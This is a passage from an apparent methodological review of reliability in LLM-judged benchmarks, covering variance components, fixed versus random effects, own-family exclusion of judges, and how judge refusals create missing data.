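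The calculation works only if the pilot varied the generator and the judge separately. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, uses the same kind of formula to decide whether an audit needs more repeated queries or more models. But its published variance components come from an analysis that treats each combination of model and prompt as one unit, so they cannot be used to estimate how much of the variance belongs to the model. A benchmark with one generator has the same problem. Zhu (2026) similarly points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that one judge under one prompt has no variance component of its own, and its errors merge with the other components.

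Zhu also shows that a coefficient can mislead even when the variance components are right. The coefficient is a ratio, so it depends on how much the scored items differ. In simulations with a fixed judge error rate of 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved one common reliability statistic from 0.01 to 0.68. In the invented example, suppose the respondents differ by 5 points instead of 10, which is plausible if developers train towards similar norms. The coefficient for the design with four generators and three judges then falls from 0.82 to 0.52, although the error has not changed. Papers should therefore report the error alongside the coefficient.

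### Measured components in *Ask Which, Not How Good*

Anand measured such components for judges that score AI systems, with the systems in the place of the respondents. Because effects that all systems share cancel in a comparison, the error in a system's average score contains only the interactions with the system and the noise:

σ²_δ = σ²_si / n_i + σ²_sj / n_j + σ²_sij / (n_i n_j) + σ²_e / (n_i n_j n_r)

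Here s, i and j stand for system, item and judge, σ²_e is run-to-run noise, and n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of items, judges and runs.

From this error Anand calculates the *minimum detectable difference*, the gap between two systems above which chance is an unlikely explanation (at the usual 95% level). It is 1.96 × √(2σ²_δ), where the 2 accounts for the error in both systems' averages. In the invented example, it is 21.5 points of win rate with one generator, one judge and 300 dilemmas, and 20.1 points with 3,000 dilemmas. It falls to 13.2 points with four generators and three judges. Anand prefers this figure to the coefficient because it doesn't depend on the variance between systems, which is hard to estimate. Bootstrap intervals, from refitting the model to resampled data, were about ±7% for the minimum detectable difference and more than 100% for the variance between systems.

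The system × judge term σ²_sj / n_j doesn't contain the number of items. With one judge and unlimited items, every other error term vanishes and the coefficient approaches

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

This is a ceiling that more items cannot raise. With one generator and one judge, the ceiling in the invented example is 0.0100 / (0.0100 + 0.0036 + 0.0016) = 0.66, so 3,000 dilemmas already come close to it.

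The main experiment had 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored every answer from 0 to 5, in three runs. The items came from three public sets of chatbot prompts (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand built by keeping only items on which systems scored very differently. Six judges were current models, one from each of three price tiers at two developers. The other three were a deliberately weak judge, an old model, and a copy of one of the six served through a different provider.

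| Item set | Items | Minimum detectable difference (0–5 scale) | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine / six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 42 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 / 3 |
| Screened set | 30 | 1.24 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 17 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 / 1 |

The differences in the third column are for one judge, one run and 30 items, but the variance estimates come from all nine judges. The threshold of 0.8 is a convention.

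On MT-Bench, the variance between systems was 0.044, about 4.5% of the total variance in scores. The system × item variance was 0.286 and the three-way variance was 0.267, but averaging over 30 items divides each by 30. The ceiling of 0.60 implies a system × judge variance of about 0.029. With a single judge, this variance is not reduced by averaging, so it makes up more than half of the error at 30 items.

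A benchmark's reliability depends on which judges count as acceptable. Removing the three unusual judges raised the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.60 to 0.80 and cut the number of judges needed from 25 to five. Anand uses the six current models as the primary panel because they are the ones someone would choose today, and argues that a coefficient is meaningless without a stated set of judges.

The scoring method mattered more than the size of the panel. Scoring the same MT-Bench prompts with that benchmark's own template, which uses a 1–10 scale and some reference answers, raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data. In a smaller experiment, four judges chose between each of 12 systems and a fixed baseline on 24 items, with the two answers shown in both orders. The ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000), so the judges barely disagreed about which systems were better. However, this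 format introduced a position bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A judge in a value benchmark could likewise choose which of two values an answer favours, instead of scoring each value from 0 to 6. That might reduce the RJ term, although a result about quality may not carry over to values.

Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after adjusting for how much of the scale each judge used. Three judges from one family therefore provide less independent information than three from different families. Anand also found that judges preferred their own answers, but this preference explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the system × judge variance. If the same holds for values, removing own-family judges from a benchmark would leave most of its RJ term.

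Anand also compared these limits with published gains. The median of 60 gains was 0.28 points on the 0–5 scale, and all 17 gains on MT-Bench were below the minimum detectable difference for that benchmark. In a separate audit of published work, fewer than one in four papers stated whether they ran their evaluation more than once.

The ceiling follows from algebra and holds for any benchmark with this design, but its value is less certain because the six current judges came from only two developers and Arena-Hard had only 17 items. The study also did not treat the items' author as a facet, so it gives no estimate of RG. High reliability does not guarantee that a judge is accurate. On a summarisation dataset with human ratings, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, while the rank correlation with expert opinion rose only from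 0.60 to 0.71.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds a much larger role for the judge because it studies absolute error. Three judges rated 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in strictness between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%. Most of that 43.8% would cancel in a comparison of two models. Messing's analysis omits the interaction between the judge and the tested model, the only judge term that affects such a comparison no matter how many items there are. His figures therefore describe the risk in calling a model 94% safe or in ranking one respondent's values, while Anand's apply to claims that one model is better than another.

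*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about how large an RG term could be. It splits the variance in the scores of seven models on 15 multilingual benchmarks. On understanding benchmarks, the model accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On reasoning benchmarks, the interaction between benchmark and model accounted for 46.3%, more than the model did. Benchmarks differ in subject and format as well as in who wrote them, so this interaction is probably a rough upper limit on the effect of changing the generator under a shared prompt.

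### Fixed and random effects

The worked example treats generators and judges as *random effects*, meaning draws from a larger population, so its error includes the uncertainty from which models happened to be drawn. Treating them as *fixed effects* would mean that the chosen models are the only ones of interest. This choice can completely change the answer because reliability depends on which conditions the researcher wants to generalise to, as *Beyond classical metrics* explains for recordings of brain activity.

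If generators and judges are fixed, a respondent's particular reaction to generator A counts as signal rather than error, because the question becomes how this respondent behaves on A's dilemmas. With one generator, one judge and 300 dilemmas, the signal in the invented example is then 0.0100 + 0.0036 + 0.0016 = 0.0152 and the only error is 0.0008. The coefficient is 0.95, compared with 0.62 for the same data with random effects. Four fixed generators and three fixed judges give 0.93, slightly less than the single pair. By this measure, a single-generator benchmark looks excellent and there appears to be no reason to pay for a second generator.

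*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set has wider error bars, and some pairs of models differ clearly on the benchmark questions but not on the wider set.

For binary choices, researchers can estimate the components with a logistic mixed model, which combines fixed and random effects on the log-odds scale. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistical language R, a model for free-text answers could be

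```
glmer(won ~ 0 + value
      + (1 | respondent:value)
      + (1 | generator:value) + (1 | judge:value)
      + (1 | generator:judge:value)
      + (1 | respondent:generator:value)
      + (1 | respondent:judge:value)
      + (1 | respondent:generator:judge:value)
      + (1 | dilemma) + (1 | respondent:dilemma),
      family = binomial, data = gradings)
```

Each row of data is one judge's reading of one answer, and `won` is 1 if the value in that row won. The term `0 + value` gives each value its own average, V(v). A term such as `(1 | respondent:generator:value)` gives each combination of respondent, generator and value its own random shift and estimates the variance of those shifts, which is the RG component. The model for a forced-choice benchmark omits the terms that contain `judge`. Each dilemma has two values but should have only one row per judge, for a value picked at random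 in advance, because a row for each value would count the same choice twice.

The two dilemma terms prevent a different kind of double counting, which arises because some dilemmas push every respondent the same way and several judges may read the same answer. The first effect can be large in people. In a survey that *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) analysed with a logistic mixed model, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 1.25 between scenarios and 0.55 between participants. A person who breaks a rule half the time in a typical scenario would break it about 78% of the time in a scenario one standard deviation above it.

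The variances are also on the log-odds scale. When win rates are near 50%, multiplying a win-rate variance by 16 converts it to this scale, so the invented variances of 0.0100 and 0.0036 become 0.16 and about 0.058.

To treat generators as fixed, a researcher replaces `(1 | generator:value)` with `generator:value`, which estimates a separate shift for each pair of generator and value. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, treats its two judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as fixed and includes the interaction between judge and experimental condition whenever the software can fit it. Messing also treats judge models as fixed, because researchers usually pick them "with intent" and don't aim to generalise to a population of models. *CyclicJudge* (2026) treats the judges' biases as constants of a finite panel.

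Messing's error bars, however, still allow for new judges. In Chatbot Arena data, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the full panel's average only 78% of the time at 2,000 matches. Coverage got worse as the sample grew because more matches narrowed the interval around one judge's result. Messing's wider intervals contained the panel average at least 95% of the time, but they are wider than necessary for a fixed panel.

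### The cost of having few families

A random-effects model has to estimate how much generators vary, and a handful of generators gives a poor estimate. Suppose a study measures the bias G(g, v) of four generators on one value without noise. If such biases follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for their variance in the wider population runs from 0.32 to 13.9 times the estimate. Four generators give three degrees of freedom, so the limits are 3 divided by the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, 9.35 and 0.216. If the estimated variance is 0.0036, the interval for the typical bias runs from 3.4 to 22 points.

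| Generators | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 1,018 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |

More dilemmas cannot narrow these intervals, because the measurements were already perfect. With six generators, the number in both EvalDetectBench and BenchBench, the upper limit is still six times the estimate. Pooling the estimates for 16 values would help, but only if generators differ by similar amounts on every value and a generator's bias on one value, such as Care, is unrelated to its bias on another, such as Protection.

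Interactions are easier to measure. Ten respondents and four generators give 9 × 3 = 27 degrees of freedom for RG on each value, and the interval narrows to between 0.63 and 1.85 times the estimate. This is another reason to trust comparisons between respondents over the ranking of a single respondent. But the calculation assumes that the interaction effects are independent. If one generator writes many hospital stories and five of the ten respondents react to them in the same way, the data have fewer than 27 effective degrees of freedom.

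A more basic objection is that model families are not a random sample. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* states that treating human raters as a random facet assumes they are a random sample from an infinite universe of interchangeable raters. A researcher picks Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen because they are well known and available. Developers train these models on overlapping text, and successors released within months may behave differently.

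Song and colleagues had two people and seven AI models score 120 essays by learners of Chinese, and treated all the raters as representative samples from a larger universe. But they chose the seven models deliberately, and four were versions of ChatGPT, two were versions of Gemini and one was Claude. If raters from one family tend to agree, the study has closer to three independent AI raters than seven, and its predictions for larger panels are probably too optimistic.

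Fixed effects avoid this assumption and permit a narrower claim, such as "across these four generators, respondent A favours honesty more than respondent B does". *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) limits its claims in a similar way when testing a different bias, whether earlier verdicts in a conversation sway a model's next one. The effect appeared in every provider's models, but the study covered only 12 models from five providers, with one to four from each, so it makes no claims about providers. Readers usually want to know whether a fifth generator would agree with the first four, and fixed effects give no error bar for that.

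A third possibility is to treat the families as a sample from a small population. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* lists this option as "finite random", alongside fixed and random. If a researcher can name eight developers whose models might plausibly write a benchmark, four generators cover half of them, and the standard correction for finite populations halves the generator part of the error. In the invented example, the coefficient for four generators and three judges rises from 0.82 to 0.85. The correction assumes that the four were drawn at random from the eight.

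*Partial pooling* pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group's own data are noisy. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends it for evaluations with little data. Suppose one respondent favours honesty 12 points more on one generator's 75 dilemmas than the main effects predict. Chance alone contributes a variance of 0.25 / 75 = 0.0033 to that gap, and real RG effects have a variance of 0.0036. The best estimate keeps 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0033) = 52% of the gap, or about 6 points. Ordinary fixed effects would report all 12 points, and across hundreds of respondent-generator combinations, some large gaps would appear by chance.

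Partial pooling can be justified without treating developers as a random sample, as long as the researcher had no reason, before seeing the data, to expect any particular generator to differ from the rest. That seems reasonable for generators, but less so for matched-family cells, which there is reason to expect will differ, so the model should include a separate fixed term for them. With four families, the amount of pooling is itself uncertain because it depends on the poorly estimated variance. A Bayesian model supplements the data with a prior, an assumption about which variances are plausible. Uppadhyay and colleagues use priors that favour small variances. A study with few families should therefore fit the model under at least two different priors and report whether the conclusions change.

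The fairest report would probably give both a fixed-effects result for the named generators and a rough random-effects range for a new one. If respondent A leads respondent B on the dilemmas of all four generators, the conclusion does not depend much on whether generators are treated as fixed or random. If A leads on two and trails on two, the fixed-effects average might still be precise, but it is not a reliable predictor of the result for a fifth generator.

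### Why the runs must repeat

In a crossed design with one observation per cell, the highest-order interaction and the noise merge into a single residual. Suppose that respondent A chooses honesty in a dilemma and respondent B doesn't. A might always choose honesty there and B never, which is an interaction between respondent and dilemma. Or both might choose it half the time and have differed by chance on this occasion. A single run produces the same record in either case. For this reason, *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) warns that its own residual is not "pure repeat noise", since its model has no interactions.

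Repeating the same dilemma separates run-to-run variance from variance between dilemmas. Lee's respondents repeated their choices 92% to 99% of the time. At 95%, two runs disagree 5% of the time. A respondent that chooses honesty with probability p disagrees with itself with probability 2p(1 − p), so the run-to-run variance p(1 − p) averages half the disagreement rate, or 0.025. That is a tenth of the total variance of 0.25 for a single choice, and the rest comes from differences between dilemmas.

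The split shows whether to spend a budget on more dilemmas or more repeats. Asking each of 300 dilemmas ten times would lower the choice error only from 0.00083 to 0.00076, because repetition shrinks only the tenth of it that comes from run-to-run variation. Asking 3,000 different dilemmas once each would lower it to 0.00008. The balance can differ between kinds of question, as NIST found when it split the variance on two reasoning tasks where models averaged about 83%. Models answered each question about simple tables fairly consistently but did much better on some of these questions than on others. Their answers to each formal logic question were less consistent, and their performance varied less from question to question.

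Free-text benchmarks need to sample repeated answers to measure how much the respondent varies, and grade each answer repeatedly to measure how much the judge varies. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, isolates the judge's variation by having each judge grade every essay several times. The variance between runs describes the randomness of one model under one prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cautions against treating this variance as if it came from a group of different people. It also cannot substitute for the variance between model families.

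Repeated runs belong mainly in the pilot. Anand calculated how best to divide a fixed budget among items, judges and runs, and found that one run per item and judge was best at every budget he examined. With 120 gradings per system on MT-Bench, the best design had 30 items and four judges, and with 1,080 it had 108 items and ten judges. Messing likewise found that noise between repeated gradings contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average safety score. A value benchmark could repeat a few hundred dilemmas three or more times, spread across all generators, respondents and judges, and run the rest once.

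## Leave-one-family-out designs

In the matched-family cells of a crossed design, the respondent shares a family with the generator or the judge. Researchers who suspect favouritism in these cells often leave them out and call the result a leave-one-family-out design. Researchers also use this name for a stability check that works differently, so the two procedures need separate labels.

Under *own-family exclusion*, each respondent's score comes only from dilemmas that other families wrote and grades that other families gave. Claude's score, for example, leaves out Claude's dilemmas and grades, so respondents from different families take slightly different tests. In a *drop-one check*, researchers remove one generator or judge family for all respondents, recompute the results, then restore that family and remove the next. All respondents take the same test each time, and researchers use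 the check to see whether the results depend heavily on any single family.

*AlienBench* (2026), which measures how structurally novel models' outputs are, tests ranking stability and judge favouritism separately. To test stability, it drops each judge in turn and counts the ranking as stable if it correlates with the full panel's ranking at 0.9 or more, a threshold set in advance. To test favouritism, it removes the judge from a model's own provider and checks whether that model falls in the ranking. The paper reports no sign of favouritism, but notes that this test misses score changes too small to change a rank.

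### Cells and cost

Suppose five families each supply one model for all three roles, giving 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of generator, respondent and judge. Own-family exclusion leaves each respondent four generators and four judges, which is 16 of its 25 combinations, or 80 overall. In 20 of those 80, the generator and judge still share a family, as when GPT grades Claude's answer to a GPT dilemma. Requiring all three families to differ leaves 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, and also guards against a judge that interprets its own family's dilemmas in a particular way.

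| Families | All cells | Own-family exclusion | All three families different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 12 (44%) | 6 (22%) |
| 4 | 64 | 36 (56%) | 24 (38%) |
| 5 | 125 | 80 (64%) | 60 (48%) |
| 6 | 216 | 150 (69%) | 120 (56%) |

Suppose five generators write 200 dilemmas each, and each of five respondents gives three free-text answers per dilemma. A full crossing needs 1,000 × 5 × 3 = 15,000 answers and, with five judges, 75,000 judgments. Under own-family exclusion, each respondent answers 800 dilemmas and four judges grade each answer, for a total of 12,000 answers and 48,000 judgments. The 60-cell rule needs 36,000 judgments. These savings are useful, but a study that can afford 48,000 judgments can probably afford 75,000.

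Judges can also grade several answers in one call. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 35 questions each, answer all 420, and grade one another's answers. Without self-grades, that makes 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 judgments, but if each judge reads all 12 answers to a question together, the grading takes only 12 × 420 = 5,040 calls. The answers then need to be shuffled. With a fixed order, the model in the first slot scored 0.39 points higher on a 10-point scale than it did with shuffled answers.

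### How exclusion creates a false gap

Suppose all five respondents are equally honest. Each chooses honesty in 60% of the dilemmas from generators B, C, D and E. Generator A writes dilemmas in which honesty requires giving up less, and each respondent chooses it in 70% of those.

| Respondent | On A's dilemmas | On each other generator's | Average over all five | Average without own family's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
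| A | 70% | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| B, C, D and E | 70% | 60% | 62% | 62.5% |

In the full crossing, generator A's tilt adds 2 points to every respondent, so it cancels when respondents are compared. Under exclusion, it adds 10 / 4 = 2.5 points to B, C, D and E and nothing to A, because respondent A never answers generator A's dilemmas. Respondent A then looks less honest than the others only because its own family writes dilemmas that make honesty easy.

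The false gap between two respondents is the difference between their families' tilts, divided by the number of families minus one. With three families, it would be 5 points. Judges create the same problem. If judge A also credited honesty 10 points more often than the other judges did, the five-family gap would double to 5 points. Adding dilemmas makes the false gap look more certain, because it narrows the error bars.

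Leaving out a judge only when it would score its own family's model can easily do more harm than the favouritism it is meant to prevent. In *Re-Search* (2026), models try to rediscover the ideas of published papers by asking yes-or-no questions, and three of the six competing models also serve as judges. Own-family favouritism changed the final scores by at most 0.08 points, while one judge was about 1.2 points more lenient than the others towards all models. If the final score is the plain average of three judges, leaving out the lenient judge for its own family's model would lower that model's score by about 0.4 points, five times the largest effect of favouritism.

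*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on how well they respond to users who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A majority vote of three judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decided whether each reply met criteria written for that conversation. Eleven of the models, including the leader, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, shared a developer with one of the judges, so Rein and colleagues rescored each of the eleven without the judge from its own family.

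Every score fell when a judge was removed, because two judges must agree unanimously, whereas three need only a majority. To measure this effect, Rein and colleagues removed the same judges for the 14 models with no relative on the panel. On a scale from 0 to 1, those models lost 0.076 without the Llama judge, 0.061 without the Claude judge and 0.023 without the Gemini judge. Muse Spark 1.2 lost 0.069 without the Llama judge, slightly less than the unrelated models, so its score shows no sign of favouritism. If the researchers had used the average loss of 0.053 as the baseline for every judge, the Llama judge would have seemed to favour Muse Spark 1.2 by 0.016, and the Gemini judge would have seemed biased against its own family by about 0.03.

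### Repairs

The most general fix is to fit the additive model, with one main effect for each respondent, generator and judge, to the remaining cells. In the example, the results for respondents B to E show that generator A's dilemmas raise the honesty rate by 10 points, so the model predicts that respondent A would have chosen honesty in 60 + 10 = 70% of its own family's dilemmas. With that cell filled in, all five respondents average 62% and the false gap disappears.

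Leaving out a matched cell has the same effect on the other estimates as giving that cell its own free parameter. With five families of generators and respondents, this leaves 11 degrees of freedom. The model assumes that generator A's tilt is the same for every respondent. If respondent B reacts unusually strongly to A's dilemmas, a quarter of its extra reaction ends up in the estimated tilt.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive abilities, uses such a statistical model to estimate a leniency offset for each of five judges. Any one of the five can then score a new model and place it within three ranks of its position on the scale that all five define, which helps when the budget is small. The correction matters less as the number of families grows. In *Agents-as-Peers*, where each model lost one of 12 judges, adding offsets for judge severity moved no model by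 more than one rank.

A simpler fix, which needs no statistical model, is to compare two respondents using only generators and judges from other families. A and B would be compared on dilemmas from C, D and E, graded by the same three families, which leaves 9 of the 25 generator-judge combinations and 600 of the 1,000 dilemmas. Neither respondent is scored on A's dilemmas, so the tilt in those dilemmas cannot affect the comparison. With only three families, one combination would remain. The pairwise results may also not form a consistent ranking, because each pair is compared on a different set of dilemmas. A could beat B on dilemmas from C, D and E, B could beat C on those from A, D and E, and C could still beat A on those from B, D and E.

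Other studies get the same protection by changing what they compare. For *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) chose sentences that were hard for current models, then tested whether this choice had affected particular families. They compared each family's change in score with the change for all other families, so a general shift in difficulty cancels out. In *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of epidemiology questions, Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote alternative sets of questions, and the researchers excluded both families from the respondents. The model rankings from the two sets correlated at 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00 on the benchmark's three parts. This design leaves fewer respondents, but they all answer the same questions.

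### Dropping one family at a time

A drop-one check avoids the false gap because every respondent loses the same cells, but it can make a result look more secure than it is. Suppose respondent X leads respondent Y on honesty by 10, 2, 3, 1 and 4 points on five generators' dilemmas, an average of 4. Dropping each generator in turn gives average leads of 2.5, 4.5, 4.25, 4.75 and 4 points, so X always stays ahead. Yet the average lead has a standard error of 1.6 points, and a 95% interval for the lead across generators in general runs from −0.4 to 8.4.

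The two results differ because dropping a generator moves the average by only a quarter of the distance between that generator and the average. The five averages also share most of their data, so they are bound to be similar. Rank correlations between a full panel and a panel with one judge missing are high for the same reason, so a threshold such as 0.9 is fairly easy to meet. Replacing the whole panel is a harder test. When Rein and colleagues did this, the new judges scored models 0.045 lower on average but ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996.

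The check is much better at finding one family that dominates a result. Awuni and colleagues estimated how strongly four families of judges prefer their own family's answers. The estimate was 0.067 with all four families, 0.037 without Qwen, and between 0.071 and 0.091 when one of the other families was dropped instead. Nearly half of the average preference depended on Qwen. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, found that judges accounted for 54% of the noise in its scores with four judges and 45% after dropping one. It reported this range instead of a single figure.

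A summary correlation can also hide a large change for one respondent, which is a reason to report every rank. *The One-Word Census* (2026) scores 105 models on how closely their one-word answers match other models' answers. When each model was compared only with models from other families, the ranking barely changed (correlation 0.993), but GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 25th to 17th. GPT was the largest family, with 16 models, so its members had the most models removed from their comparisons.

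### What exclusion leaves in the scores

Like crossing, own-family exclusion cannot remove a tendency that all the families share, such as making Privacy the easy choice. Each respondent's 16 remaining cells still contain that tendency, along with any mistakes that all the judges make.

Exclusion also depends on how researchers define a family. Rein and colleagues treated Muse Spark as a relative of the Llama judge because Meta develops both, although they are separate product lines. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is harder to place because DeepSeek trained a Llama model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. A cautious design would exclude both the DeepSeek and Llama families for that respondent.

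A more serious limitation is that a study without matched-family cells cannot estimate own-family effects. If Claude chose honesty 15 points more often on dilemmas it wrote than the main effects predict, the 80 remaining cells would look the same as if there were no such difference. The researchers could say that own-family effects did not enter their scores, but not whether those effects exist or whether ignoring them made earlier benchmarks wrong.

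It is therefore better to collect the matched cells but keep them out of the headline scores. In the example with 1,000 dilemmas, they add 27,000 judgments (75,000 instead of 48,000). A study that needs only a rough estimate could collect them for a tenth of the dilemmas, which would add 2,700 judgments. Margalit and colleagues similarly recorded each model's grades of its own answers but excluded them from the ranking. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers, the grades from other models correlated with accuracy at 0.90 and the self-grades at 0.54. This supports exclusion, but some of the difference would appear even without favouritism, because 11 judges contribute to each peer score and only one to each self-score.

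Estimating the effect from the matched cells still requires removing the main effects. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a test of judges, found that every judge did worst on Grok's answers, and removed that difference by comparing different judges on the same answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual intuition, subtracted each judge's general leniency before looking for same-vendor effects.

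Another paper called *Mind the Gap* (2026), unrelated to the rerun of AIRiskDilemmas, evaluated an AI agent that maintains documentation and included a smaller probe. Three judges from other families supplied all its headline numbers, and a fourth judge from the agent's own family graded the same material separately. Out of 1,121 factual statements, the fourth judge marked 279 correct and 164 incorrect, while the panel marked 245 correct and 57 incorrect. The fourth judge was more willing to give a definite verdict either way and showed no consistent preference for the agent. But the agent was the only system under test, so the probe could not separate the judge's general habits from its treatment of its own family.

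### Judges from families outside the study

If no judge shares a family with any respondent, no judge has to be excluded and every respondent gets the same judges. Judge main effects then cancel as they do in a full crossing. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 models on Indian financial regulation and at first used one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. He then regraded all 12 models on 344 items (4,128 judgments) with Microsoft's phi4-mini, which shares no family with any of the 12.

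The drawback is that the strongest models are usually the ones under test, so a neutral judge is often weaker. phi4-mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters, agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 79.9% of the 874 answers that both graded. Pall treats neither as the ground truth. In a value benchmark, where the judge must decide whether an answer favours Care or Justice, a small neutral judge might easily add more error than it removes.

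Researchers can also reduce a related judge's influence by adding neutral ones. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, two of the three judges were also contestants, and the top of the ranking depended on a single judge. *K-Bench* recommends excluding contestants from the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them. If judges' scores are averaged, a 10-point own-family bias in one judge adds 3.3 points on a panel of three and 1.4 on a panel of seven. *K-Bench* also removed model names from everything the judges read, but this does not hide a model's writing style.

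The other models in a study need the same attention. In the simulated consultations in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the tested models play the doctor and a Mistral model always plays the patient, because no tested model or judge comes from Mistral. A value benchmark could also choose generators from outside the tested and judging families, but it would need several, since using only one would repeat the problem with AIRiskDilemmas.

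### Missing cells

Some cells stay empty because a judge refuses to grade. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated safety audits, in which one model builds a scenario to test another. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts (14%), and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9 (1%). The transcripts Opus 5 declined came from 33 scenarios, mostly about hacking or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

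Such gaps are far from random. For example, a value benchmark would lose many of its conflicts between Protection and Freedom but keep nearly all its conflicts about workplace honesty. Refusals can also depend on the respondent. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of designing DNA constructs, Claude Mythos 5.1 was asked to regrade 450 attempts by six systems and declined 63. The published counts imply that it declined one of Claude Opus 5.5's 75 attempts and 12 or 13 of every other system's. The judge may have recognised something familiar in Claude's work, or Claude may have written less alarming submissions. Own-family exclusion would not explain the pattern in either case.

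Ahlqvist and colleagues normally average the two judges' scores, but use a single score when only one judge gave one. This creates another false gap if the judges differ in strictness. Suppose one judge credits Protection 10 percentage points more often than the other. When that judge refuses to score an answer, the remaining score is on average 5 points below the pair's usual average. If it refuses 1% of one respondent's answers and 17% of another's, the second respondent scores 0.8 points lower than the first because of the refusals alone. That gap is small for an overall score, but it could be much larger for a value that appears mainly in the refused dilemmas.

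To compare audit methods, Ahlqvist and colleagues used a better rule. If a judge refused a scenario under one method, they dropped that scenario for that judge under every method. A value benchmark can likewise drop a dilemma for every respondent when a judge refuses to grade at least one respondent's answer to it. The comparison is then fair, but it covers only dilemmas on which the judge graded every answer. An additive model can keep the partial data, as long as the refusals don't depend on how the respondent would have scored.

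Retrying can recover some missing scores. In *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests advice to religious users, two judges each had 99,900 cells to grade, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was missing only two after the researchers resubmitted the empty responses. Retries failed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental hygiene chatbot, because the judges ran without randomness and reproduced the same unreadable outputs. The missing scores in that study were concentrated in particular judges and metrics, and for one judge in longer prompts.

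When a judge refuses often, it is usually simpler to replace it for the whole study. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) first used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge their simulated audits, but because of its refusals they replaced it with three judges from families that had no other role in the study: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two transcripts were too long for MiniMax M2.5 and were excluded from the analysis.

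Excluding a scenario generator caused a larger loss. Safety filters blocked GPT-5.6 Sol's requests in two of the three conditions of the harmful-instructions experiment, so Slater and colleagues excluded all of its scenarios from that analysis. A value benchmark with four generators could lose a quarter of its most sensitive dilemmas this way. A pilot that counts refusals by topic, generator, respondent and judge would reveal the problem in time to change the panel.

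## Experiments that cross judges with respondents

The benefit of own-family exclusion depends on how differently judges treat particular respondents. Several experiments from 2026 measured this by giving the same answers to judges from different families. The judges mostly scored how good an answer was, not which value it favoured, so the results show how judges behave but don't translate directly into changes in a value profile.

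### Four open-weight families

Awuni and colleagues used four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) as both respondents and judges. The respondents answered 194 prompts from three public sets of chatbot questions. The four answers to each prompt make six pairs, and every judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

An answer scored 1 if a judge picked it both times, 0 if the judge never picked it, and 0.5 if the verdict changed with the order. Averaging over prompts and opponents gives P(j, r), the support that judge j gave to respondent family r:

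P(j, r) = 50% + S(r) + RJ(r, j)

S(r) is the general strength of family r's answers, and RJ(r, j) is the extra support they get from judge j. Every judge's average is 50%, so there is no term for the judge alone. The four strengths sum to zero, as do the RJ terms for each judge and for each respondent.

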